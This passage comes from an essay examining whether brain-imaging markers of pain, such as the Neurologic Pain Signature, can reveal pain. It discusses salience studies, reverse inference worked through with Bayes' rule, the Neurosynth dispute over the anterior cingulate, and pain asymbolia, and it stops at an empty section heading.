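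Pain and the brain response can even move in opposite directions. Sleep deprivation weakens the brain's electrical response to painful stimuli but tends to make them hurt more.

The tones and flashes produced a response without pain, which is a failure of specificity. The repeated laser pulses still hurt but produced a much weaker response. This is a failure of sensitivity, and it would matter for a patient whose pain is constant and therefore no longer novel. It is less clear how far this applies to fMRI signatures. The NPS was trained on images of ten seconds of heat, whereas the electrical response to a laser pulse mostly reflects the pulse's onset. Legrain and colleagues cite an fMRI study that also suggested the BOLD response could fade while the pain continued, but most of their evidence on repetition comes from scalp recordings.

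### Two people who cannot feel pain

Defenders of the pain matrix replied to the four-senses experiment that the loud tones and bright lights might have been slightly painful. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tried to rule this out by scanning two people who had never been able to feel pain. Both had mutations in the gene SCN9A that disabled the sodium channel Nav1.7, which injury-detecting nerve endings need to signal pain. Their sense of touch was intact.

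The researchers pressed a sharp point, 0.2 millimetres wide, against the back of the right hand of the two pain-free people and four controls of similar age who feel pain normally. Each person received 24 one-second presses. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two groups rated the strength of the sensation about equally, at 4.6 for the pain-free pair and 4.4 for the controls. All four controls said it was painful, with an average pain rating of 3.2, while the pain-free pair felt no pain. Yet both members of the pair showed activity in the regions that painful stimuli usually activate, and the researchers found no significant difference in activity between the groups, either across the whole pain matrix or in any of the four regions they checked.

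Tor Wager, who led the work on the NPS, objected to the comparison in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*. He argued that the researchers had no basis for measuring a difference because they had not isolated the pain-related activity in the controls. In his view, they should have made the stimulus stronger, measured how much brain activity rose as it became more painful for the controls, and compared this with the rise in the pain-free pair. His objection is reasonable because a firm jab from a sharp point produces a strong sensation of touch as well as pain. If touch accounts for most of the brain's response, the two groups will look alike even if pain adds something in the controls.

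The study's small size makes this worse, because with two people in one group and four in the other, only a very large difference would have been statistically detectable. Failing to find one therefore means little. The study's other finding is stronger because it doesn't depend on a comparison with the controls. Both pain-free people had significant activity in the pain matrix, which shows that these regions can respond strongly to a stimulus that causes no pain. Mouraux, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that he would have been more cautious if this had been the only evidence, but that it was convincing alongside the earlier experiments.

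The capsaicin test described in the previous section came closer to what Wager wanted. It involved another person with a sodium channel mutation, whose NPS score did not rise. The regions may therefore respond in people who can't feel pain while a particular pattern within them does not, though one person is very little evidence. Neither study can separate pain from nociception, because these mutations stop the signal before it reaches the brain.

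### Comparing pain with equally salient stimuli

If salience accounts for the brain's response to pain, that response should be indistinguishable from the response to something harmless but equally salient. Liang, Su and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction with two sets of scans in *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity*. Mouraux and Iannetti, who had raised the objection, were co-authors.

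One set was the Oxford data from the four-senses experiment. The researchers selected subgroups of eight to ten volunteers in which the laser and the harmless stimulus had almost the same average salience. The other set came from 51 new volunteers in Tianjin, who received painful laser pulses and harmless electric pulses at two strengths. The researchers paired individual laser pulses with electric pulses that felt equally intense, giving average ratings of 4.33 and 4.34.

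They first compared the average activity in ten regions, five on each side of the brain. In the Oxford data, none of them reliably separated pain from touch. In the Tianjin data, all except the left and right cingulate responded more strongly to pain. Small samples therefore partly explain the earlier impression that pain and touch produce the same response.

The researchers then trained a classifier to sort images into pain and touch. Like the NPS, it gives each voxel a weight, but it uses the weights to choose a category instead of predicting a rating. The researchers adjusted the images so that the classifier could use only the spatial pattern, not the overall strength. A classifier trained on the Tianjin images correctly identified 80% of the Oxford images, and one trained on the Oxford images identified 69% of the Tianjin images. Guessing would give 50%, and both results were statistically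 significant. The 80% is imprecise because the Oxford comparison had only ten people and 20 images, but the transfer between scanners and countries is impressive.

Salience also had its own pattern of brain activity, though it was less stable than the pattern for pain. Classifiers trained to separate more salient or intense stimuli from weaker ones, regardless of which sense was stimulated, scored 70% and 58% when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, and the 70% was not statistically significant. The pain classifier transferred better, which should not have happened if it had been detecting salience. The comparison is imperfect because the Oxford volunteers rated salience and the Tianjin volunteers rated intensity.

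Liang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the rest of the brain, outside the pain matrix. In the Oxford data, these separated pain from the white disk with 100% accuracy and pain from the tone with 90%. The rest of the brain includes the visual and auditory cortices, so a classifier can make these distinctions using the responses to the disk and the tone. For the same reason, any marker that researchers test only against photographs or sounds could seem more specific to pain than it is. Accuracy was only 55%, close to chance, for the harder comparison between pain and touch. In the larger Tianjin dataset, regions outside the pain matrix did help to separate pain from touch, but those patterns did not transfer to the Oxford data.

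The matched design rules out salience as the main explanation for the classifier's success, but other explanations remain possible. The laser was the only stimulus that felt hot and the only one that engaged the spinothalamic pathway, which carries signals about heat and injury up the spinal cord. A classifier could have learned to recognise either of these differences. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their pattern, which they trained on brief laser pulses, may not apply to lasting pain.

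#### Heat against unpleasant sound

Another research group questioned whether ratings can match salience across senses. A person who rates a burn and a tone as 6 out of 10 may be using the scale differently for each. Horing, Sprenger and Büchel (2019), in *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience*, measured salience by sweating instead. Arousing events make people sweat slightly, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. The researchers analysed 26 people whose skin responses to heat and sound were about equal, and gave them eight-second stimuli at six strengths. Three strengths of heat were below the pain threshold and three above it, and the sounds were split the same way around the point at which they became unpleasant.

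Horing and colleagues then looked for any area that met four conditions:

1. Painful heat activates it more than painless heat.
2. Painful heat activates it more than unpleasant sound.
3. Its activity rises more steeply with ratings of painful heat than with ratings of painless heat.
4. Its activity rises more steeply with ratings of painful heat than with ratings of unpleasant sound.

A region that measures temperature would fail the comparisons with painless heat, and one that responds to arousal would fail those with sound. The search covered the insula and surrounding areas on the right side of the brain, opposite the heated arm. The one area that passed was at the back of the parietal operculum, part of the secondary somatosensory cortex. About a centimetre further forward, activity rose at similar rates with painless and painful heat.

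One weakness of the comparison is that skin conductance measures bodily arousal, which is related to the capture of attention but isn't the same thing. The volunteers rated the sounds as more aversive than the heat, by about 13 points out of 100, which strengthens the result because the operculum still responded more strongly to the heat. However, the researchers excluded many volunteers whose skin responses did not fit, and the only harmless touch they used was mild heat. They describe the operculum as specialised rather than specific to pain.

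Horing and colleagues found no overlap between the areas activated by heat and by sound, even with a lenient statistical threshold, whereas Mouraux and colleagues had found overlap nearly everywhere. The most likely reason is timing. A five-millisecond laser pulse is so brief that most of the brain's response may consist of noticing it, while eight seconds of heat leaves time for other processing. If this is right, the salience objection applies most strongly to very brief stimuli, which its supporters have mainly used.

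#### Differences between people

Zhang and colleagues, who studied why some people are more sensitive to pain than others, also gave their 399 volunteers harmless touches, sounds and visual stimuli. As in the earlier work, all four kinds of stimulus activated largely the same regions. People who found the painful stimuli more intense also had stronger responses to them across much of the brain. The same relationship appeared in several areas for touch, but only in small, scattered ones for sound and vision.

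The pain map overlapped little with the others. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical maps), its overlap was 0.18 with touch, 0.01 with sound and 0.006 with vision. These figures exaggerate the differences because each map includes only voxels whose correlations passed a statistical threshold, which leaves out correlations just below it. When Zhang and colleagues compared the correlations directly, pain differed from sound and vision throughout the pain matrix, but from touch only in a few small areas. Their results are therefore hard to explain by general salience alone, but they are much weaker evidence that pain differs from other bodily sensations. They also concern lasting differences between people, so they don't show that a marker could detect whether someone is in pain at a given moment.

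#### Mapping the insula

The insula has featured in nearly every version of this dispute. *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* (Kwon, Bo, Wager and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest map of it so far, based on pooled scans of 540 people from 36 datasets. The data covered pain, pleasant or rewarding experiences, unpleasant experiences without pain, and demanding mental tasks.

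Showing that a brain region is selective for pain requires evidence that it responds to pain and evidence that it doesn't respond to other things. An ordinary significance test can provide only the first, because failing to find a response doesn't show that there is none. Kwon and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis of an effect with how well they fit the hypothesis of no effect. They counted a voxel as selective for pain if the odds were at least 4.32 to 1 that pain activated it, and the evidence also favoured no activation, or a drop in activity, in each of the other three conditions.

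Of the 6,012 voxels in the insula, 320 were pain-selective, mostly in its middle and rear parts. Another 120, near the top of its front part, responded in all four conditions, as the salience account predicts. In separate data from 608 people, the pain-selective voxels again responded more to pain than to the other conditions. Because the insula contains both kinds of voxel, activity in the insula as a whole is weak evidence of pain.

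Kwon and colleagues did not match the conditions for salience or include harmless touch, so some of the 320 voxels may respond to bodily sensation in general. When they compared their map with a database of published studies, the pain-selective voxels were associated with touch and food as well as pain.

### The dorsal posterior insula

The dorsal posterior insula, the upper rear part of the insula, has been the strongest candidate for a pain centre. In a 2015 study, Segerdahl and others at Oxford scanned this area using arterial spin labelling, which measures blood flow directly, and argued that it had a fundamental role in human pain. According to Scientific American, the study presented the area as the brain's "ouch center", several influential scientists published a rebuttal, and researchers later found that the area also responded to painless stimuli. Liang and colleagues list Segerdahl's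 study among work on this region, and fault most of that work for lacking control stimuli of equal salience or intensity.

The experiments with better controls had mixed results. Mouraux and colleagues found that the posterior insula responded to harmless touch and to sound, but not significantly to the white disk. Horing and colleagues found that the dorsal posterior insula responded more to heat than to sound, but it did not meet all four of their conditions. Kwon and colleagues did not find selectivity for pain in several parts of it, and think their method may explain this. To combine scans from many laboratories, they removed differences in the overall activity of the insula. Pain activates the insula more widely than the other conditions do, so this step also removed some of the response to pain. When they used methods that kept these differences, pain-selective activity appeared in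 the posterior insula.

The best evidence for the dorsal posterior insula comes from surgery and electrodes. Kwon and colleagues cite several studies in which electrical stimulation of the area reliably made people feel pain, which stimulating few other parts of the brain's surface seems to do. These results support a causal role in pain, but they don't show that the activity fMRI records there occurs only during pain, as a marker would require.

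### Salience as part of pain

The philosopher Kim Soland argues that pain and salience, which both sides have so far treated as rival explanations, are partly the same thing. In *Pain Intensities*, a summary of a 2026 paper, Soland writes that the strength of a pain, as distinct from its unpleasantness, reflects how much attentional processing the brain devotes to its representation of the harmful stimulus.

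Soland thinks that a stimulus at 108°F (about 42°C), roughly where heat starts to hurt, feels much stronger than one at 106°F. If the felt strength of a pain simply represented the temperature, it should feel only slightly stronger, because the two temperatures are so close. The felt strength must therefore represent something else, and attention is a good candidate. Pain draws attention unusually strongly, and people who are absorbed in a demanding task report less pain.

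If Soland is right, the finding that the pain matrix tracks salience doesn't show that it is unrelated to how much something hurts, because activity that reflects the salience of a burn would also reflect its painfulness. This would help a marker measure the strength of pain in someone already known to be in pain, but not establish that the person is in pain, because a loud bang can draw just as much attention. On this view, the burn is painful because the attention goes to a representation of a harmful stimulus, and a marker would have to detect that too.

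The repeated laser pulses are a difficulty for Soland's view. The second and third pulses were less surprising and produced smaller responses, so if those responses measure salience, these pulses should have hurt less, but they didn't. Soland could reply that the electrical response reflects only the initial shift of attention, and that the total attention paid to each pulse stayed the same. That may be true, but it would also weaken the case for reading salience from those responses. The jump at the pain threshold has another possible explanation, since additional nerve fibres start to respond at about that temperature and may change the signal itself.

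### Regions and patterns

Activity somewhere in the pain matrix is not good evidence of pain. Tones, flashes and harmless touches produce it in ordinary people, and a sharp point produced it in two people who could not feel pain. Some smaller areas, including the back of the parietal operculum and parts of the middle and posterior insula, respond more strongly on average to pain than to other stimuli. But a strong enough response to something else could still exceed a weak response to pain.

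Distributed patterns of brain activity have a better claim to being specific to pain than single regions do. When Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, the pattern across the whole pain matrix could separate pain from touch, but no single region could. Zhang and colleagues' model predicted pain sensitivity almost as well when they removed any one area, but its predictions failed when they kept only one. These results support Wager's view that information about pain lies in the pattern of activity across regions, even if the individual regions respond to many things.

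This is evidence that such patterns exist, but not that any particular signature is one of them. Liang and colleagues trained new classifiers and compared their maps with the NPS only by eye. Both maps had positive weights in the insula, the thalamus and the secondary somatosensory cortex, but the NPS's negative weights in regions such as the posterior cingulate were mostly absent from the new maps. A pattern that separates averaged images of pain from equally strong touch with 69% to 80% accuracy is also far less reliable than the near-perfect figures for separating heat from warmth suggest. It could still be detecting heat or nociception when no pain is felt.

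## Reverse inference and the odds that a positive reading is right

When researchers measure a signature's sensitivity and specificity, they already know which people are in pain. A doctor who scans a patient who cannot report pain has only the score and has to infer from it whether the patient is in pain.

### Poldrack's analysis

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist then at UCLA, complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference. Researchers conclude that a task involves some mental process because it activates a brain region that was active during that process in earlier studies. For example, one team found more activity in rats' striatum, a region associated with reward, while they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

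This inference is not logically valid. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a burst pipe would have the same effect. The inference would be valid only if the region were active during that mental process and at no other time. Poldrack thought it could still provide some evidence, just as a wet street makes it more likely that it has rained, and tried to measure how much.

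He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons, to examine Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. A 20-millimetre cube there showed activity in 166 (19%) of the 869 comparisons that involved language and 199 (8%) of the 2,353 that did not, so activity was about 2.3 times as common with language as without it. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that a task involved language should raise that estimate to 69% after seeing the activity, a modest gain for one of the best-known pairings of region and function in the brain. The ratio rose to 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and fell to 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one, so activity somewhere in a large region is weaker evidence than activity at a precise spot.

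### Bayes' rule in odds form

Poldrack's calculation relies on Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% means odds of 1, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. For a pain marker, the rule is:

odds of pain after a positive reading = odds of pain before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The likelihood ratio is the rate of positive readings among people in pain divided by the rate among everyone else. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

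In the 2013 study of people who had been through a break-up, the NPS had a sensitivity of 85% for painful heat and a specificity of 73% when people looked at a photograph of their ex-partner. The likelihood ratio for a positive reading is therefore 0.85/0.27, or about 3.1. The table shows how much a positive reading raises the probability of pain at that ratio.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
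|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3.15 | 76% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.032 | 3% |

Wager and colleagues also report that 76% of the positive readings in this comparison were correct. The figure matches the top row because each volunteer contributed one image from the heat condition and one from the ex-partner condition. Half of the images therefore showed pain, a mix that few wards or clinics would have.

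The likelihood ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 40 volunteers. The 95% confidence intervals run from 76% to 94% for sensitivity and from 61% to 84% for specificity. Combining the two lower limits gives a ratio of 1.9, and combining the two upper limits gives 5.9. If a patient had a 10% chance of being in pain before the test, a positive reading would raise that chance to between 18% and 39%.

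The rarer pain is, the more specific a marker must be for a positive reading to be trustworthy. Raising the probability of pain from 1% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 99, which at 85% sensitivity means a specificity of 99.1%. To be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is that low, researchers would have to test about 350 people who were not in pain and get no false alarms.

When pain is likely, a negative reading is more interesting than a positive one. Suppose a patient has just had major surgery and has an 80% chance of being in pain. A positive reading raises this to 93%, but most doctors would have given painkillers anyway. A negative reading multiplies the odds of pain by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, or 0.15/0.73. This lowers the probability to 45%, but withholding painkillers on that basis would be reckless.

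### Continuous monitoring

Hospitals might want to run a marker continuously and have it raise an alarm whenever a patient's score is high. If it took 10,000 independent readings, 100 of them while the patient was in pain, then at the error rates above it would catch 85 of the 100 and miss 15. It would also raise a false alarm in 27% of the other 9,900 readings, or 2,673 times. About 97% of its alarms would be false, and nurses would soon learn to ignore them. Raising the cutoff would reduce the false alarms, but the marker would then miss more of the pain.

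Repeated positive readings add less evidence when their errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, each reading would multiply the odds of pain by 3.1, and four consecutive positives would raise a 1% probability to about 50%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because some people have high baseline scores for reasons unrelated to pain. In the extreme case, 27% of people would always exceed the cutoff when they were not in pain and the rest never would, while 85% of people would always exceed it when they were. A hundred positive readings from one patient would then be no better evidence than the first. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can calculate the probability of pain after several positive readings without knowing where.

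Comparing each patient's score with their own earlier score, as in the forced-choice test, would remove the baseline. But this requires a scan from a time when the patient was known to be free of pain, and someone who has been unable to communicate since an accident may not have one.

### What the marker was tested against

The likelihood ratio, like specificity, depends on what pain is compared with. In the break-up study, with the same people and the same cutoff, the ratio for painful heat was 7.1 against a friend's photograph, 3.9 against mild warmth and 3.1 against the ex-partner's photograph. With a 10% prior, a positive reading would mean a 44% chance of pain if the only alternative were viewing the friend's photograph, but 26% if it were viewing the ex-partner's.

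Outside the laboratory, people who are not in pain are in many different states, and the overall false-alarm rate is an average over all of them:

false-alarm rate = Σⱼ P(state j, given no pain) × P(positive reading, given state j)

Suppose a hypothetical marker detects 85% of pain and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when people are resting and 60% of the time when they are short of breath. For patients who spend a tenth of their painless time short of breath and are resting otherwise, the overall false alarm rate is 10.5% and the likelihood ratio is about 8. If they spend half of it short of breath, the same marker has a false alarm rate of 32.5% and a ratio of 2.6. The overall rate also depends on how often the marker raises false alarms in states that researchers have never tested, and experiments that match pain with equally salient stimuli supply only a few of these missing rates.

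### Neurosynth and the anterior cingulate

Pooling thousands of published studies lets researchers check many alternatives at once. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni created the Neurosynth database for this purpose, and Wager's team used it to choose which voxels to include in the NPS. Software collects the locations of brain activity reported in each paper, along with the words in its abstract. It classifies papers only by how often they use particular words, so a paper that uses "pain" often enough counts as a study of pain.

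For each word and each point in the brain, Neurosynth can produce three different numbers:

- The forward probability is how often studies that use the word report activity at that point.
- The reverse probability is how often studies that report activity at that point use the word. Because some words are far commoner than others, the website calculates this as if every word appeared in exactly half of all studies.
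- The z-score measures how surprising the link between word and activity would be if the two were unrelated.

Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, applied these measures to the upper part of the anterior cingulate. Many kinds of task activate this region, and different researchers had linked it to mental effort, conflict between competing responses, salience and pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger examined 21 words from these four categories. The forward maps showed at least some activity in the region for every word, but only the reverse maps for "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered most of it.

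They then compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight evenly spaced points. "Pain" had a significant z-score at seven of them, "conflict" at one, and the other two words at none. When they compared all of Neurosynth's several hundred psychological terms, "pain" ranked first at six of the eight points. They concluded that pain was the best single description of what the region does. If they were right, activity there would be good evidence of pain.

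#### Yarkoni's objections

Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, rejected the conclusion within days. His main statistical objection is that a z-score measures how sure one can be that a link exists, not how strong it is. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can produce a more significant result than a trial of talking therapy with 100, even if the therapy works better. Similarly, pain has been studied often, so one can be very sure that its link with the cingulate exists. But the number of studies can't fully explain the high z-scores for pain, because "executive" appeared in more studies than "pain" (531 against 410) and still had low z-scores.

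The terms rank differently by reverse probability than by z-score. At one point in the region, the top terms were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At another, "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" tied for first at 79%. Yarkoni acknowledges that these estimates are erratic for rare words, but thinks the solution is to wait for more data.

He also objected to the choice of comparison topics. Fear, reward and control of automatic body functions, such as heart rate, all have significant links with the region in Neurosynth, but none was among the main comparisons. When Yarkoni compared pain directly with other topics, pain studies reported activity in the region significantly more often than studies of touch or emotion, but not significantly more often than studies of fear, salience or automatic control. These direct comparisons use only a few hundred studies each, so they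 could easily miss a real difference.

Another of his objections applies to nearly all research on pain markers. Researchers can easily cause strong pain in a scanner by turning up a hot probe, but most emotion studies show people pictures that upset them only slightly. A region that contributed equally to pain and disgust would then respond more in the pain studies because the pain was more intense. A signature could seem specific to pain for the same reason, and its false positives would appear only when it was applied to people who were terrified or strongly disgusted.

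#### The reply

Lieberman and Eisenberger published a reply, which Yarkoni quotes at length in *Still not selective* (2015). They distinguished a strong sense of "selective", in which only pain activates the region, from a weak one, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other processes of interest do. They said they had meant the weak sense, as most of their colleagues did when they used the word. They had left out fear because they saw it as related to pain. On their account, the region acts as an alarm that responds to several kinds of distress. They had used z-scores because they wanted to know whether there was evidence for inferring pain from activity, not how large the effect was.

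The appeal to ordinary usage is fair, since no experiment can include every alternative. But the weak sense depends on which processes the researchers find interesting, and Yarkoni points out that anyone could use it to show the region is selective for fear by leaving out pain. The alarm theory also undermines the claim in the paper's title. If the region responds to fear and other distress as well as pain, a doctor who sees activity there can't tell from that alone which the patient has.

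Yarkoni uses Bayes' rule to answer the point about z-scores. The figure of 82% assumes that "pain" appears in half of Neurosynth's studies, and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. "Pain" actually appears in only about 3.5% of the studies, and with that prior the same evidence gives about 14%. For most of the region, Yarkoni puts the probability of pain at no more than 10%. "Motor", which appears in about 18% of studies, would be a much better guess, even though its z-scores in most of the region are lower than those for pain. But the frequency of "pain" in Neurosynth isn't the right prior either, because it measures how often scientists study pain, not how often people feel it. Yarkoni concludes that the choice of prior usually matters more than the brain activity does.

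#### Counting the studies by hand

Ten researchers made a similar case in Wager, Atlas and colleagues' *Pain in the ACC?*, a letter about the paper. Poldrack and Yarkoni signed it, as did Iannetti, who had opposed Wager in the dispute over salience. To avoid relying on word counts, Wager and his laboratory members took one of the seven points that had seemed selective for pain and found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of it. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240. Of these, 12% were about pain, half were about cognition and a fifth were about social or emotional processes. According to Mouraux and Iannetti, attention accounted for 19%, and memory and emotion for 12% each.

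The letter also cites recordings from individual neurons, which show that only a small minority in this region respond to pain. Because the region has about 550 million neurons, the signatories think it is a mistake to look for a one-word description of it. The region's function is still uncertain. *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues) discusses the idea that it helps people choose how to respond to harm or error, but notes that the evidence is limited.

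The 12% figure, like the 82% figure, has to be compared with the base rate. If roughly 3.5% of all the studies are about pain, then activity at this point more than triples the probability that a study is about pain, a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. This is moderate evidence, and it fits Yarkoni's view that parts of the region respond preferentially to pain. It is far too weak to diagnose pain from activity there unless pain was already likely.

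### Do pattern classifiers escape the problem?

Some philosophers defend reverse inference without using priors, by asking only which of two hypotheses makes the observed activity more likely. This approach is called likelihoodism. In the break-up study, a positive reading favours heat pain over heartbreak by 3.1 to 1, whatever the prior. Likelihoodism is a sensible way to compare two theories about what a task involves when researchers can't agree on a prior. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know how probable pain is, and with a ratio of 3.1 that can be high or low depending on how likely pain was before the reading.

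Another defence is that the criticism applies only to an older method. In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the philosophers Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan distinguish inferences based on the location of brain activity from those based on its pattern. Location is informative only if the region is selective, and most regions aren't. But two mental states that activate the same regions may still produce different patterns within them, and a classifier can learn the difference. Del Pinal and Nathan argue in *The Future of Cognitive Neuroscience?* that decoding these patterns is a more convincing answer to the problem of selectivity. The evidence on pain partly supports this, since patterns have distinguished heat from rejection, and pain from equally salient touch, in regions that respond to both.

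Daniel Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, denies that decoding provides a new solution to the problem of reverse inference. One reason for doubt is that a typical classifier, like the NPS with a cutoff, sorts every image into one of two categories, so a classifier trained on pain and touch will label an image of a grieving person's brain as either pain or touch. Lieberman and Eisenberger had made the related point that a classifier that separates pain from a memory task can't show whether a region is selective for pain compared with everything else. A good pattern can greatly raise the likelihood ratio, but its users still need a prior and a list of alternatives.

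Weiskopf's argument depends on what people want from a reverse inference. Sometimes they want to predict a mental state, and any reliable sign is enough. Doctors, for example, use a blood test for haemoglobin A1c to detect diabetes, although a raised level doesn't cause the disease. At other times, researchers want to learn which brain activity produces the mental state. Weiskopf thinks that decoding is good for prediction, but that many studies present their results as if they had also found the activity that produces the mental state.

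Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, gives three reasons why classifiers that decode a mental state usually haven't identified the process behind it. Classifiers pick up activity that may play no part in the process, and one study decoded reinforcement, the brain's response to reward and punishment, from 30% of all voxels. Settings that make a classifier more accurate can also make its weights less stable and harder to interpret biologically. And a classifier can show which activity goes with a mental state, but not whether that activity is a cause of the state, an effect of it, or neither.

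A signature that predicts pain in healthy volunteers may fail in a patient whose brain differs from theirs, so it matters why the signature works. Suppose it relies heavily on activity that prepares the arm to pull away from heat. In healthy volunteers, this activity and pain nearly always occur together, so the signature works well. But a brain injury could destroy one and spare the other. The score would then be wrong, and a nurse couldn't tell from the score alone. Doctors would have better reason to trust the signature in such a patient if there were evidence that it measures the activity that produces pain.

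## Why a measure of pain is not a measure of suffering

Even a perfect pain marker, one that scored high whenever someone was in pain and low otherwise, would not establish that the person was suffering. Most people mind being in pain, so a high score would usually be good evidence of suffering. But some people report pain that doesn't bother them, and many people suffer without being in pain. If the brain handled the unpleasantness of pain separately from the sensation, researchers could try to measure the unpleasantness directly, which would make it easier to identify pain that doesn't bother someone.

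### Sensation and unpleasantness in the brain

*Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (Gerrans, 2024) describes two pathways for signals about injury. One leads to the somatosensory cortex and the insula, and supports the sensation of pain. The other leads to the insula, to regions involved in emotion and eventually to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and supports the distress. The two pathways overlap in the insula.

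Drugs and surgery provide some of the evidence for this split. Low doses of morphine mainly suppress activity in the amygdala, the front of the insula and the cingulate, and patients on morphine often report that their pain is still there but no longer troubles them. Surgeons have also treated severe chronic pain with lobotomy, which cuts connections to the prefrontal cortex. Bain (2014) notes in *Pains that Don't Hurt* that these patients said they still felt the chronic pain but no longer minded it, yet they winced and pulled away from new pains. Lobotomy may therefore have relieved their anxiety about the old pain without making pain itself less unpleasant.

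Stronger pain is normally more unpleasant, so researchers needed a way to change one without the other. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and others used hypnosis. They suggested to hypnotised volunteers, who held a hand in painfully hot water, that the pain was becoming more or less unpleasant, and measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET). The water was between 45 and 47.5°C, adjusted so that each person rated the pain between 40 and 60 out of 100, according to Rainville in *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*.

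The suggestions changed how unpleasant the pain was but not how strong it felt. Activity in the anterior cingulate was higher when the volunteers found the pain more unpleasant, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex did not change significantly. Rainville (1998), in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation*, describes a second experiment in which suggestions about how strong the pain felt mainly changed activity in the primary somatosensory cortex. *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* presents the two results as a double dissociation, in which each kind of suggestion changed one region and left the other largely unchanged.

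In the second experiment, however, making the pain feel stronger also made it more unpleasant. If the cingulate simply encoded unpleasantness, its activity should have changed too, but the change was smaller and not statistically significant. The insula, which many researchers also link to unpleasantness, showed no difference in the first experiment. Rainville concluded only that the regions are partly segregated. Even if Rainville is right about the cingulate's role, the region responds to so many other things that its activity would be weak evidence that a patient found something unpleasant.

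### Pain asymbolia

Pain asymbolia is a rare result of brain damage, usually in or near the insula. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a case in 1928, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. Patients say that a pinprick or a burn is painful, but they typically don't pull away, grimace or get upset, and some smile or laugh. Bain points out that their heart rate and sweating still increase normally, and that they had felt ordinary pain for years before the damage, so they probably know what "painful" means.

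Patients with asymbolia also tend to ignore threats that don't involve pain yet. One man recognised the horn of an oncoming lorry but did not react, and was nearly run over. Others did nothing when an experimenter warned that a painful stimulus was coming.

Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. Nikola Grahek, whose 2007 book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* introduced asymbolia to philosophers, thought their pain lacks the component that makes ordinary pain unpleasant and motivates people to escape it. Bain objects that a missing component of pain can't fully explain why the man ignored the lorry, because people who have never felt pain still try to avoid injury.

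Colin Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* (2015) that the patients have lost the capacity to care about their bodies. On this view the pain itself is normal, but the patient's relationship to it has changed, as in depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from their own bodies or experiences. This explains the patients' indifference to lorries and warnings. Bain replies that if their pain is as unpleasant as anyone else's, it is hard to see why they don't even wince.

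Bain combines the two ideas. In his account, an unpleasant pain represents part of the body as damaged or in danger, and also represents this as bad. Someone who doesn't care about their body no longer experiences damage to it as bad, so the pain loses its unpleasantness. The same lack of care explains their indifference to threats.

If a patient with asymbolia had a high NPS score while a doctor held something hot against their arm, then on Grahek's and Bain's views the score would correctly indicate pain, but it would be a mistake to infer suffering from it. On Klein's view, the pain would be unpleasant but would not matter to the patient. Whether that counts as suffering depends on whether a state can be bad for someone who doesn't care about it, which a scan could not settle.

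In *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind reject the assumption that these patients are in pain, arguing that the clinical evidence does not support it. The cases are few, and many of the patients also had aphasia, which impairs the use or understanding of language. Two patients in a 1948 report said repeatedly that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Griffith and Kind also argue that the usual interpretation contradicts itself, because if pain by its nature has both a sensory and an affective part, the sensory part alone can't be pain.

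Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the cases are rare and ambiguous but think the conclusion goes too far. Pain may be a category whose members usually share certain features, none of them essential, just as a person on dialysis is still human without working kidneys. Some of the patients had no aphasia and described their experiences as pain, and those who never called them pain may have been misdiagnosed. Duval and Klein also point to more common experiences, such as the detached pain that patients on morphine report, and depersonalisation, which by some estimates as many as 70% of people experience at least once.

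These more common cases are better evidence than asymbolia that people can have pain without minding it, although someone on a high dose of morphine may not report their experience reliably. They also matter more in practice, because many doctors treat patients who have had morphine or have brain damage near the insula, while few will ever meet a patient with asymbolia.

### A patient who lost the insula, cingulate and amygdala

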